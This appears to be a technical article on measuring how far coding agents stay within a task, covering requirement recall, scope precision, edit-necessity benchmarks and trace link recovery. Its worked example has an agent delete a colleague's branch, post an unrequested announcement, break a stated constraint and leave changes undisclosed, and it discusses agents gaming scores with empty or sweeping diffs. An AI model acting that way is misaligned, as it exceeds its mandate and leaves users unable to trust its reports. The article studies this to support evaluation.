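The inventory also records whether the user's "effective mandate" covered the action. This means whatever a reasonable user would think they had authorized, given the request, its constraints and any permission they gave along the way. The remaining entries cover whether the agent disclosed the action, how easily someone could reverse it and which system it affected. An inventory for the export task might include these entries:

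| Action or assumption | Label | Within the mandate? | Disclosed? | Reversible? | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added the JSON export | Requested core | Yes | Yes, afterwards | Easily | Local files |
| Ran the tests | Necessary collateral | Yes | Yes, afterwards | Nothing to reverse, according to the log | Local machine |
| Saved all records as one JSON list instead of one record per line | Silent assumption | Unclear | No | Easily | Local files |
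| Deleted a colleague's branch | Destructive shortcut | No | No | With effort | Shared repository |
| Announced the option on the issue tracker | Unauthorized write | No | Yes, afterwards | Only partly, since people may have read it | Issue tracker |

The reviewer can add the agent's actions to the matrix as extra columns. The deleted branch then becomes an orphan with no changed lines. It may still be the most serious orphan, since a developer can discard the retry loop before merging but has to recover the branch.

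The JSON layout would not show up as an orphan, because either layout satisfies R1 as the developer wrote it. Listing the assumption lets the developer say that the program reading the file expects one record per line.

A complete list of commands may not show everything those commands did. For example, the log may show that the agent ran the tests but not that the tests contacted an outside service. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reviewing the diff comes too late to prevent this, or to stop a command from exposing a secret or the agent from changing a shared branch. A reviewer has to read the scripts the agent ran to find such effects, and a developer has to restrict the agent's permissions before it starts to prevent them.

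## How do precision and recall measure whether an agent kept to its task?

The matrix for the export task shows what the agent missed and what it added. To compare agents over many tasks, a team needs numbers. The forward trace gives requirement recall, the share of requirements that the delivered work meets. The backward trace gives scope precision, the share of delivered changes that a requirement justifies.

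- Requirement recall = requirements met ÷ requirements in the request
- Scope precision = justified changes ÷ all delivered changes

Both terms come from information retrieval, where recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. Researchers also use them to measure how accurately a person or tool finds trace links. Here they measure the agent's work, assuming the links are correct.

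### Scoring the export task

The agent added the JSON option and the help text, so it met R1 and R3. It broke R2 by changing the dates in the CSV output, and it never implemented R4, the exit code. Its recall is 2/4, or 50%.

R2 is a constraint, and some reviewers would leave it out of recall because an agent that does nothing meets every constraint. Without R2, recall is 2/3, or 67%, but it no longer reflects that the agent broke something. It is clearer to report separately that the agent delivered two of the three things the developer asked for and that it broke the one constraint.

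If the JSON export had produced files that no program could read, R1 would still have four linked hunks, but recall would drop to 1/4.

The reviewer has to choose a unit for measuring precision. Requirements justify H1 to H5, five of the eight hunks, so precision by hunk is 5/8, or 62.5%. Those five hunks contain 57 of the 100 changed lines, so precision by line is 57%.

Precision by line and precision by hunk are close here only by chance. If the unrequested retry loop had 200 lines instead of 36, precision by line would fall to 22%, while precision by hunk would stay at 62.5%. Precision by line is a better guide to how much extra code someone has to review, but padding can raise it. Replacing the 20-line test with a 200-line one would raise it to 85% without removing any unrequested work.

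How the reviewer treats tests matters almost as much. If the reviewer decides that nobody asked for H4, precision drops to 50% by hunk and 37% by line. If the reviewer leaves tests out of the calculation, precision is 57% by hunk and 46% by line. A precision figure therefore means little without the unit and the rule for tests.

### A one-line change that breaks a constraint

H7 is the worst of the three orphans in the diff, because it breaks the CSV constraint and could make other programs misread the dates. Yet removing H7 would raise precision by line only from 57.0% to 57.6%, while removing the retry loop would raise it to 89%.

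Counting hunks instead of lines gives H7 more influence on precision, but no more than any other orphan. Removing either H7 or H6, the harmless renaming, would raise precision from 62.5% to 71.4%. The deletion of the colleague's branch happened outside the diff and changed no lines, so it doesn't affect precision by line.

One remedy is to weight each change by the harm it could do and divide the weight of the justified changes by the total weight. If H7 has a weight of 10 and every other hunk has a weight of 1, precision falls to 5/17, or 29%. If H7 has a weight of 5 instead, precision is 5/12, or 42%. The request gives no basis for choosing between these weights, so two careful reviewers could report different scores for the same diff.

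Lim and Neo have a language model give one score from 1 to 10 for how far an agent's actions went past the user's mandate, and another for how serious the consequences were. Scoring these separately helps distinguish a large but harmless addition from a small but damaging one.

Even then, an average can hide the serious cases. Lim and Neo ran 900 audits in which one model played the user and continued real coding sessions with the agent under test. The three agents averaged between 1.38 and 1.53. About seven in ten sessions got the lowest possible score, and a small group of worse sessions raised the averages above that minimum. For a single task, listing the broken constraints and damaging actions beside the precision figure is probably more useful than any weighting.

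### Why the two scores should stay separate

In information retrieval, precision and recall share a numerator, the number of relevant documents found. Requirement recall and scope precision have different numerators because recall counts met requirements and precision counts justified changes, and neither score can be calculated from the other. In the export task, for example, five justified hunks serve only two met requirements.

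People often combine precision P and recall R into an F-score, usually F1, which is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, 2020) explains that the harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two values and is zero if either is zero. An agent therefore can't get a good F1 by doing well on one score and very badly on the other.

F1 doesn't show whether an agent left out required work or made unjustified changes. Suppose one agent meets one of three requirements and adds nothing else, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%. Another meets all three, but only a third of its changes are justified, so its precision is 33% and its recall is 100%. Both have an F1 of 50%, but the first agent's user has to ask for more work, while the second agent's user has to find and remove code.

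F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the task. A developer working on a prototype may mind missing features more than extra ones, while a maintainer of payment software may mind extra features more. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, notes that the general formula allows other weights but people commonly use equal ones, and argues that the measure is unsuitable for most purposes.

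An agent can easily game either score when it is reported alone. It can avoid every orphan change by making no changes. Precision is then 0/0, which is undefined, and a team that records it as 100% rewards the agent for doing nothing. In the export task, an empty diff would meet only the CSV constraint, so recall would be 1/4, or 0/3 if the constraint isn't counted.

An empty diff is correct when the existing code already meets the requirement. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tested agents on 200 already-fixed issues, and they still changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases. Agents did much better when told to reproduce the bug first and make no change if it was gone. With that instruction, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 88.5% of these tasks, up from 60.5%.

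The same instruction made results worse when the earlier fix was faulty and the code still needed work. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 93.6% of these tasks, up from 77.3%. A team that measured only unrequested changes would have recorded an improvement in both experiments.

An agent can game recall by rewriting everything. A new version of the whole export tool might meet all four requirements, for a recall of 100%, while changing thousands of lines that worked. Precision by line would be very low, but precision by hunk could be perfect, because a file in which every line has changed is a single hunk, and that hunk contains the code for the JSON option. A reviewer should split such a hunk before scoring it.

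### The Precise Debugging Benchmark

Scoring an agent automatically requires knowing which changes the task called for. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) meets this requirement by inserting bugs into correct programs. A language model adds, deletes or changes one line, and the benchmark keeps the result only if the program then fails its tests. The correct repair is known because it reverses that edit.

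A program can contain up to four of these single-line bugs. They must be independent, meaning that fixing one neither creates nor removes the need to fix another, so the benchmark places them at least three lines apart. A manual check found that planted bugs still affected each other, but in only about 1.65% of cases.

Recall is the share of planted bugs that the model fixed. To check each bug, the benchmark combines the model's edit for that bug with the known repairs for the others and runs the tests. A model that fixes two of three bugs therefore has a recall of two thirds, even though its program still fails the tests.

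Precision is the share of the model's edited lines that its successful fixes needed. For each fixed bug, the benchmark looks for the smallest continuous part of the model's edit that still passes the tests. It credits those lines up to the length of the known repair plus a tolerance, ε, which is two lines for single-line bugs. The tolerance allows for slightly longer fixes, but only if they need the extra lines.

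- Precision = sum over fixed bugs of min(lines the fix needs, lines in the known repair + ε) ÷ all edited lines

For example, suppose a program has three single-line bugs and a model edits ten lines:

| Edit | Lines edited | Lines credited |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes bug 1 with one line | 1 | 1 |
| Fixes bug 2 with three lines, all needed | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to fix bug 3 and fails | 2 | 0 |
| Renames variables in correct code | 4 | 0 |

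Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 4/10, or 40%. Without the tolerance, the fix for bug 2 would count as one line instead of three, and precision would be 20%. If that fix had needed five lines, it would still have counted as only three.

The benchmark has one set of 5,751 programs with single-line bugs and a second set of 484 cases with larger bugs. The second set consists of 256 standalone programs with bugs of up to four lines and 228 cases from files in real repositories, where a bug can cover up to 30 lines. The tolerance for the second set is one line.

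In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models on 1,205 of the single-line tasks. Their results are in the last four rows of this table. All scores are percentages. The three groups of tasks differ in difficulty, so scores can't be compared directly across groups.

| Model | Tasks | Precision | Recall | Programs passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-line bugs | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
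| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single-line bugs | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Single-line bugs | 45.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Single-line bugs | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Larger bugs | 77.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Larger bugs | 77.8 | 83.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Larger bugs | 60.9 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | Larger bugs | 50.5 | 62.7 | 65.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Larger bugs | 45.7 | 62.3 | 43.4 |
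| GPT-5.1-Codex | Larger bugs | 37.1 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,205 single-line tasks | 61.5 | 87.9 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,205 single-line tasks | 57.8 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 1,205 single-line tasks | 55.3 | 78.2 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,205 single-line tasks | 53.5 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often on the single-line bugs (76.1% and 75.7% of the time), but their precision was 39.7% and 71.8%. Test results alone would not have shown this difference. The newer GPT models did better than GPT-5.1-Codex on both measures, but GPT-5.6 Sol still had a precision of only 61.5% while passing 86.1% of its tasks.

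The single-line set exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers started with 7,589 programs and removed those that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. On the full set, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of 50.3%, and the models ranked in the same order by precision.

These models had instructions to make minimal edits. When the researchers dropped that instruction for a sample of 500 tasks, precision fell for every model they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%.

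On another sample of 500 tasks, the models could make up to three attempts, and in one version they could also see the tests and error messages. They fixed more bugs, but their precision mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision of the systems with this access, at about 50%.

A low precision score usually means the model edited code unnecessarily. The researchers inspected a sample of repairs by hand, including some that fixed every planted bug but had imperfect precision. In 66.8% of those, the model had also changed correct code, and in 7.8% it had rewritten the whole solution. Experienced Python developers rated how targeted the repairs were, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the precision scores (rank correlation 0.72).

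In 1.9% of the same group, however, the model had fixed a real bug already in the original program, and the benchmark counted that repair as unnecessary.

Recall has a different weakness, because it depends on matching the model's edits to the planted bugs. A program can pass every test and still have a recall below 100% if the model rewrote so much that the benchmark can't match each edit to a bug. That explains most of the passing programs with imperfect recall. In a fifth of them, though, the bug had more than one minimal fix, and the model used a different one from the benchmark's.

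Zhan and colleagues also used the scores to train models, and found that optimizing only one score had drawbacks. When they rewarded a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, only for passing tests, it passed 55.1% of the tasks and edited an average of 13.8 lines per task, although the known repairs needed four lines at most. Adding precision to the reward cut the average to 2.6 lines, but the pass rate fell to 52.3%. Adding recall instead raised the pass rate to 57.2%, but precision was only 52.2%.

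The model with the best balance was trained with a reward that combined test results with an F-score, with recall set to 100% for any program that passed. It passed 55.3% of the tasks, edited three lines on average and had a precision of 64.9%. An F-score can therefore be useful for training, even though it describes poorly what went wrong in a single task.

### Measuring excess edits in a single function

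In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) also planted bugs, but they measured the size of each repair instead of checking which of its lines were necessary. They made one or two small changes, such as replacing < with <=, to each of 400 Python functions averaging about ten lines. No function needs more than two lines changed to repair it.

The main measure counts changes to tokens, the names, operators and punctuation marks that make up code. It is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the buggy function into the model's repaired version, divided by the number of tokens in the longer of the two. The excess is this figure minus the same figure for the known repair. If a function has 100 tokens, the known repair replaces one and the model replaces 21, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

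One task required a one-line fix to a function. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of them to validate and clean the input. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues labeled 530 of the most heavily edited passing repairs and found that 64% added such broad checks or fallbacks. More seriously, 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects, as H7 does in the export task.

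They then added an instruction to the prompt to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The repairs also added 26.6% less complexity, measured from branching and nesting. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, so smaller edits didn't reduce correctness on these tasks.

The clause helped most with the models that edited most. It lowered the score of GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort from 0.299 to 0.159, and that of Claude Opus 4.7 at the same setting from 0.075 to 0.059. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 edited more than twice as much as Claude did without it. Adding the clause can reduce unrequested edits, but the choice of model may matter more.

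A large excess is a good reason to inspect a repair, but it doesn't prove that the agent went beyond its task. One annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and could reach a verdict on 96. Of these, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, and the other 17.7% were valid fixes that took a different approach.

### From planted bugs to open-ended requests

The export task has no known correct diff, since an agent could meet R1 in more than one way. Real bug fixes vary too. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared correct patches from four models with the human patch for each issue, and found at least two different solutions in 77.29% of cases. In 11.21%, the four models and the human developer each produced a different solution.

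Zhu and colleagues therefore exclude new features and large reorganizations from their measure. Zhan and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tested their models on real issues from SWE-bench Verified, so instead of reporting precision, they compared the number of changed lines with the number in the human patch. They leave the choice of a reference for long agent tasks to future work.

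The human patch isn't a very reliable reference either, because it may contain unrelated changes, like the commits in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*. An agent that makes as many unrelated changes as the developer would appear to have no excess.

Human patches can also fall short of a requirements checklist. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* scored 500 merged patches against checklists written for their tasks. The average score was 0.814, and only 59 patches satisfied every item. The results don't show how much of the shortfall came from the patches, from checklists that were too strict or from mistakes by the judge. An agent that scores 80% on such a checklist may therefore have done as well as the developer whose patch was merged.

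Scope precision is based on whether a requirement justifies each change, so it doesn't require a correct diff. A related score, necessity precision, treats a change as unnecessary if the tests still pass without it. It would probably count the help text in H5 as unnecessary, even though the developer asked for it. Scope precision gives H5 full credit, but a person or a model has to judge the links between requirements and changes. Supporting changes serve the same purpose here as the tolerance in the Precise Debugging Benchmark. The benchmark can set that tolerance at two lines, but a reviewer has to decide whether each import or updated call was needed.

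Recall is less certain too, because the number of requirements depends on how a reviewer splits the request. If a reviewer split R1 into accepting the `--json` option and writing valid JSON, the agent would meet three of five requirements instead of two of four, and recall would rise from 50% to 60% for the same work. Teams comparing agents should therefore write one list of requirements before anyone sees a diff and use it for every agent. Otherwise a reviewer may unintentionally split the request in a way that favors what the agent delivered.

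## Can reverting each change show whether the task needed it?

Linking each change to a requirement takes judgment. Undoing one change at a time and rerunning the tests is a more mechanical check. If a test then fails, the task needed the change, at least by the standard of those tests. If every test still passes, the change may be unnecessary. This check is stricter than structural coverage analysis, which only finds code that the tests never run. Unlike the Precise Debugging Benchmark, it doesn't require a known correct repair.

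### Delta debugging

The idea comes from delta debugging, a method for finding which of many changes causes a failure. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, describes a new release of the debugger GDB that differed from the previous one by 178,000 lines and no longer worked with his graphical front end. In its basic form, the method splits the changes into two halves, applies each half to the old version and runs a test. If the test fails with one half applied, the method splits that half again. If the test passes with either half, the failure must come from a combination of changes, so the method searches each half while keeping the other applied. Zeller's program found the one responsible change in GDB within a few hours.

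Zeller later used the method to shrink program inputs. *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* reduces 896 lines of HTML that crashed the Mozilla browser to the single line that caused the crash. Finding the smallest possible set of changes could mean testing every combination, and 20 changes have more than a million combinations, so Zeller aims for a 1-minimal result, in which removing any single change makes the failure disappear. Removing two or more changes at once might still leave a smaller set that fails.

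### Delta Residue Attribution, step by step

Goel and colleagues apply the same idea to patches that pass. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution (DRA), starts from a run in which the agent solved its task.

1. **Replay the edits.** A program applies the agent's logged edits to the original files in order and records which step last wrote or deleted each line. The researchers discard the run if the result doesn't exactly match the submitted patch.
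2. **Split the patch.** The program divides the patch into units, using the rule for blocks of changed lines described earlier.
3. **Trace each unit.** Each unit belongs to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines. Fixed rules and a language model label the purpose of that step, such as reproducing the bug, testing a hypothesis or writing the fix.
4. **Revert one unit.** The program restores that unit's original lines and leaves the rest of the patch in place.
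5. **Rerun the task's tests.** If the patch no longer passes, the unit counts as needed. The program then puts the unit back and moves on to the next one.

The share of needed units is the patch's necessity precision (NP):

- NP = units whose removal makes the tests fail ÷ all units in the patch

A patch with an NP of 100% is 1-minimal.

In the paper's example, the function parse_date raises an error when it receives an empty string, and the issue asks for it to return None. The agent's patch has four units: the fix, a check on the input's type, a renamed variable and a debugging message. The test fails only when the program reverts the fix, so NP is 1/4.

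This check doesn't work for tests that the agent wrote. SWE-bench resets the test files before grading, so reverting an agent's test usually doesn't change the result. Goel and colleagues therefore concentrate on code units. To find out whether the added tests were useful, they planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the tasks' own tests.

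### How much code the tests don't require

The study covers 7,660 solved runs of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, with 18 models. Of these, 6,728 are from SWE-bench Verified and 932 are from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. The researchers graded the human developers' patches for these tasks in the same way.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but much of the difference was tests and documentation. On average, 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. On DeepSWE, the figures were about 20% for agents and 22% for developers.

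The 11% figure is an average over patches, and small patches lower it. A patch with only one code unit counts as 100% needed, because reverting that unit would bring back the original bug. Half of the developers' patches have only one unit. Across all patches, 26% of the agents' code units were unneeded (3,987 of about 15,190), compared with 33% of the developers'.

Models that solve similar shares of tasks can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and left an average of 0.34 unneeded code units per solution, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left an average of 1.23.

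Unneeded code often changes what a program does. Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts, called probes, that run the changed code on various inputs. They compared the results with and without each unneeded unit. Of the 3,559 units they probed, 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the issue. A reviewer can't safely skip reviewing such code just because the tests pass without it.

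### When agents write the unneeded code

Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code units while making the fix and another 11% while revising it. Only 154 units came from debugging steps, although Goel and colleagues had predicted before the main experiments that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging.

In 3,031 of the graded runs, the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed. Going back to that point reduced the number of code units only from 7,419 to 7,269, so stopping the agent earlier would remove few of them.

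Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, instead blame the agent's search for a solution, in which it tries several repairs and leaves traces of the failed ones. In one Linux kernel repair, an agent changed 21 lines over three rounds of editing and testing, but the fix needed only three of those lines.

Some of this disagreement is probably about labels. Mathai and colleagues would call a failed first attempt that stays in the patch a leftover of the search, while Goel and colleagues would count it as part of the fix if the agent had intended it as the solution. The agents also behave differently. When Mathai and colleagues cleaned up patches from another agent, SWE-agent, scratch scripts for reproducing bugs made up half of the removed lines, but such scripts almost never survived in the Copilot CLI patches. *Refine After Generation* (2026) also found that extra edits to tests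 and reproduction scripts were concentrated in the systems with the longest patches. Deleting scratch files would therefore help a lot with some agents and hardly at all with others.

### Why developers' own code fails the check

A third of the developers' code units aren't needed to pass the task tests, though the developers presumably had a reason for most of what they wrote. The most likely explanation is that the tests don't check everything the code is meant to do. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark, less than half of the developers' code was needed to pass the tests.

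To allow for this, Goel and colleagues added a stronger check based on the probes, modeled on a technique from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) that generates tests to expose differences in behavior between two patches. Each probe runs on the agent's full patch, the patch without the unit, and the developer's version. If removing the unit changes the behavior and the developer's version behaves like the full patch, the unit counts as needed even though no task test covers it.

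This reclassified 1,263 of the agents' 3,559 probed units as needed. For another 1,586, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the unit, which suggests that the unit changed behavior in a way the developer didn't consider part of the fix. Most of the remaining units made no difference on any probe.

Under the stronger check, only 3% of the developers' code units counted as unneeded, but the check favors developers by design. It compares their code with their own patch, so any developer unit that changes behavior in a probe counts as needed. The researchers also tried a third rule, which counts any unit that changes behavior as needed, whoever wrote it. The table gives the average NP for code under each rule.

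| A code unit counts as needed if | Agents | Developers | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task tests fail without it | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behavior in the same way as the developer's patch | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behavior in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

The developers' score is the same under the last two rules because the two are equivalent for the developers' own code. Agents do better than developers under the first and third rules and worse under the second. The first rule penalizes useful code without tests, the second treats the developer's choices as correct, and the third gives credit for unrequested changes. The study therefore doesn't settle whether agents write more unnecessary code than developers.

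Human reviewers could help settle it, but Goel and colleagues haven't yet collected their judgments. They did find that 43% of the unneeded units lay outside every function the developer had changed. NP predicted which units lay outside those functions much better than unit size did, but this comparison again uses the developer's patch as the standard.

### Changes that work only together

Reverting units one at a time can also give the wrong answer when they depend on each other. Suppose the agent in the export task had renamed the CSV helper in two hunks, one containing the function and the other a call to it. Reverting either hunk alone would leave the function and the call with different names, so the program would crash. Both hunks would count as needed, although the reviewer could revert them together without harm.

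The opposite can happen when two changes do the same job. If an agent adds the same check for an empty value in two places, and either check is enough to pass the tests, the tests still pass after reverting only one. Both checks then count as unneeded, but reverting both would bring back the bug.

Duplicates of this kind seem to be rare. Goel and colleagues simultaneously removed all 2,717 units that were unneeded under the stronger check, and 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed. This experiment doesn't show how often the renaming problem occurs, because it never removed units that counted as needed.

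TRIM, Mathai and colleagues' method, deals with the renaming problem by removing related edits together. It first tries removing everything the agent wrote between one test run and the next, then all the remaining edits to each file, and finally each single edit. It accepts a removal only if the agent's tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. If the agent renamed the function and updated the call between the same two test runs, TRIM could remove both at once.

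Grouping also saves time. On one agent's repairs to the Linux kernel, TRIM removed 32.9% of the changed lines and a version of delta debugging removed 31.5%, but TRIM needed about half as many test runs (about 2,600, compared with about 5,200). Each run took around 30 minutes.

### Cleaning up a finished patch

A developer who wants to clean up an agent's patch doesn't have a benchmark's hidden tests. Goel and colleagues compared methods that work without them.

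In the self-audit, a model receives the issue and its own patch, has to justify every hunk, and drops any it can't justify. In some audits, a closely related model audited the patch instead. In test-based pruning, a program reverts units one by one and leaves out each unit that the available tests don't require. The available tests are those the agent ran, with or without the project's existing tests.

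In this table, precision is the share of removed code units that were unneeded under the stronger check, and recall is the share of unneeded units that the method removed.

| Method | Patches | Precision | Recall | Patches that still solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
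| Removing only what both the self-audit and the pruning in the row above select | 2,344 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

The self-audit misses almost two thirds of the unneeded code but rarely breaks the patch. Pruning finds about two thirds of that code, but more than half of what it removes was needed. Most of those mistakes involve behavior that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests cover.

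The 89.1% figure overstates how safe pruning is. The program never removes a patch's last code unit, so it couldn't change the 1,468 patches (out of 2,495) that had only one. The failures must therefore be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could have changed. Pruning also couldn't be used on most of the original 6,724 patches, usually because the log contained no test command that the researchers could run on its own.

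The self-audit's precision also depends on the standard for what counts as needed. If every unit that changes behavior counts, only 16.4% of the removed units were unneeded. But the models seem to distinguish between kinds of behavior. Among units that the task tests didn't require, they removed 40.5% of those that changed behavior in a way the developer's patch did not, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's patch.

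Asking an agent to rewrite its patch appears riskier than asking it which hunks to drop. Mathai and colleagues gave agents finished patches to shrink and let them run the tests. Depending on the setup, 3.8% to 44.9% of the results were invalid, for example because the bug came back or the patch grew longer. The agents did worst when they saw only the log of the original run, not the final diff.

On SWE-bench Verified, 327 of 330 patches still solved the task after TRIM processed them, though it left 237 unchanged. Even among the patches it changed, the failure rate was much lower than Goel and colleagues found for pruning. The two studies used different agents and extracted the agents' tests in different ways, so the results don't show which procedure is safer in general.

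Audit instructions should target the faults the agent actually makes. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) has an agent review its own patch up to three times and tells it to remove debugging output and unrelated refactoring. An agent like Copilot CLI would find little debugging output to remove. The instructions should also forbid new features, since a review can make a patch larger, as happened with the astropy task in *Adversarial Review*.

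### What the tests require and what the user asked for

Necessity precision measures whether the tests require a change, while scope precision measures whether the user's request justifies it. A change can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests require something the user didn't request. The issue reports that a function in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, misses one solution to a certain kind of equation. The developer's pull request fixed that bug and two others, and the tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only the reported bug fails. If an agent fixes all three, DRA counts the two additional fixes as needed, but in a backward trace from the issue they are orphan changes.

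OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not consistently solved. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the review covered only tasks the model had struggled with. Still, some of the code that counts as needed in the DRA study may be code that nobody asked for.

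Conversely, the developer asked for the help text in H5 of the export task, but the tests would probably pass without it.

| | The tests fail without it | The tests pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user asked for it** | H2, the function that writes JSON | H5, the help text |
| **The user didn't ask for it** | Fixes for the two unreported SymPy bugs | H8, the retry loop for uploads |

Suppose the tests for the export task run the command with `--json` and load the resulting file. The patch has seven hunks, excluding H4, which is itself a test. Reverting any one of H1, H2 or H3 makes the tests fail, so necessity precision is 3/7, or 43%. Scope precision for the same hunks is 57%, because the request also justifies H5.

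Reverting hunks can still save the reviewer some work. It shows that the import in H3 is a supporting change, so nobody has to decide whether it was "clearly necessary". It also narrows the search for orphans to H5, H6, H7 and H8, and the request then justifies H5. But the reviewer still has to compare the first three hunks with the request, in case the tests require something the developer didn't want. Reverting hunks also can't reveal the missing exit code, because the agent wrote no hunk for it.

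## How well can requirement-to-code links be recovered after the work is done?

A reviewer can link the eight hunks of the export task to its four requirements by reading them. A large system with no recorded links may have hundreds of files and dozens of requirements, so researchers have built software that proposes the missing links, a process called trace link recovery. Most of the research covers whole systems rather than single diffs, and even the best methods either miss many true links or propose far more false links than true ones.

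### Why true links are hard to find

Researchers often test recovery methods on eTour, a tourism system written in Java. Its use cases describe, step by step, how someone uses the system. In one, a tourist leaves feedback on a site. The system checks that the tourist hasn't already done so, validates the form, saves the vote and comment, and adds the site to a list of visited sites.

According to the benchmark's answer key, six files implement this use case. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues report in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* that existing methods, which first search for files with similar text, find only two of them. Both use words similar to those in the use case. Of the other four, one never mentions feedback, visits, ratings or comments. Another contains part of the validation, but in only 30 of its 281 lines. A method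 that judges each file separately also can't follow the code from the two files it found to the files they work with.

True links are rare as well. eTour has 58 use cases and 116 files. Of the 6,728 possible pairs, 308 (4.6%) are true links. The share is 3.7% in Dronology, a system for controlling drones, and 1.0% in iTrust, a health-care system. A program that proposed no links would be right about more than 95% of the pairs, so researchers report precision and recall instead of accuracy. Here the two scores describe the tracing tool, not the coding agent. Precision is the share of the tool's proposed links that are true, and recall is the share of true links that the tool proposes.

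### From matching words to language models

The earliest methods, from the 1990s and 2000s, compared the words in a requirement with the names and comments in the code. Some also used statistics on which words tend to occur together, so two texts could match without sharing terms. Later methods trained neural networks on known links. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) points out that this requires a large set of reliable links, which takes a lot of work to produce by hand. A project that needs to recover its links is unlikely to have such a set already.

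Recent systems avoid the training by combining search with a general-purpose language model. LiSSA, a leading example, converts each requirement and each file into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each requirement, it picks the 20 files closest in meaning and has a language model accept or reject each one as a link.

*How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) compared old and new methods on the same data. On the eTour dataset, the newer method, LiSSA, found 73.4% of the true links (recall), compared with 42.7% for plain word matching. However, only 40.9% of the links LiSSA reported were correct (precision), compared with 55.7% for word matching. The comparison somewhat favors word matching, because the researchers used the known correct links to choose its cutoff.

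All these methods work retrospectively, as *ReqToCode* (2026) observes. They infer why code exists from the finished text, even if the person or agent who wrote it knew the reason at the time.

### Giving the model the whole repository

LiSSA can't recover a file that its search leaves out. Across eTour, iTrust and Dronology, the 20 closest files included only 59.5% of the true links on average, so no language model could raise recall above that. Banerjee and colleagues removed the search and gave GPT-5 one requirement at a time together with every code file. They tested three ways of doing this:

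- **Single agent.** The model reads everything once and lists the files that it would link to the requirement.
- **Critic and author.** One agent proposes links, a critic flags those that look false, and an author agent decides which to keep. A true link missing from the first list stays missing.
- **Debate.** One agent argues for the files that should have a link and another for those that shouldn't. Each then challenges the other's list, so a rejected file gets a second hearing, and a judge decides.

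They also used two prompts. The conservative prompt asks which files are linked to the requirement. The comprehensive prompt adds an instruction to prefer false links over missed ones. The table gives averages over the three systems.

| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, then a language model | Conservative | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieval, then a language model | Comprehensive | 30.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% |
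| Single agent | Conservative | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Single agent | Comprehensive | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Critic and author | Comprehensive | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
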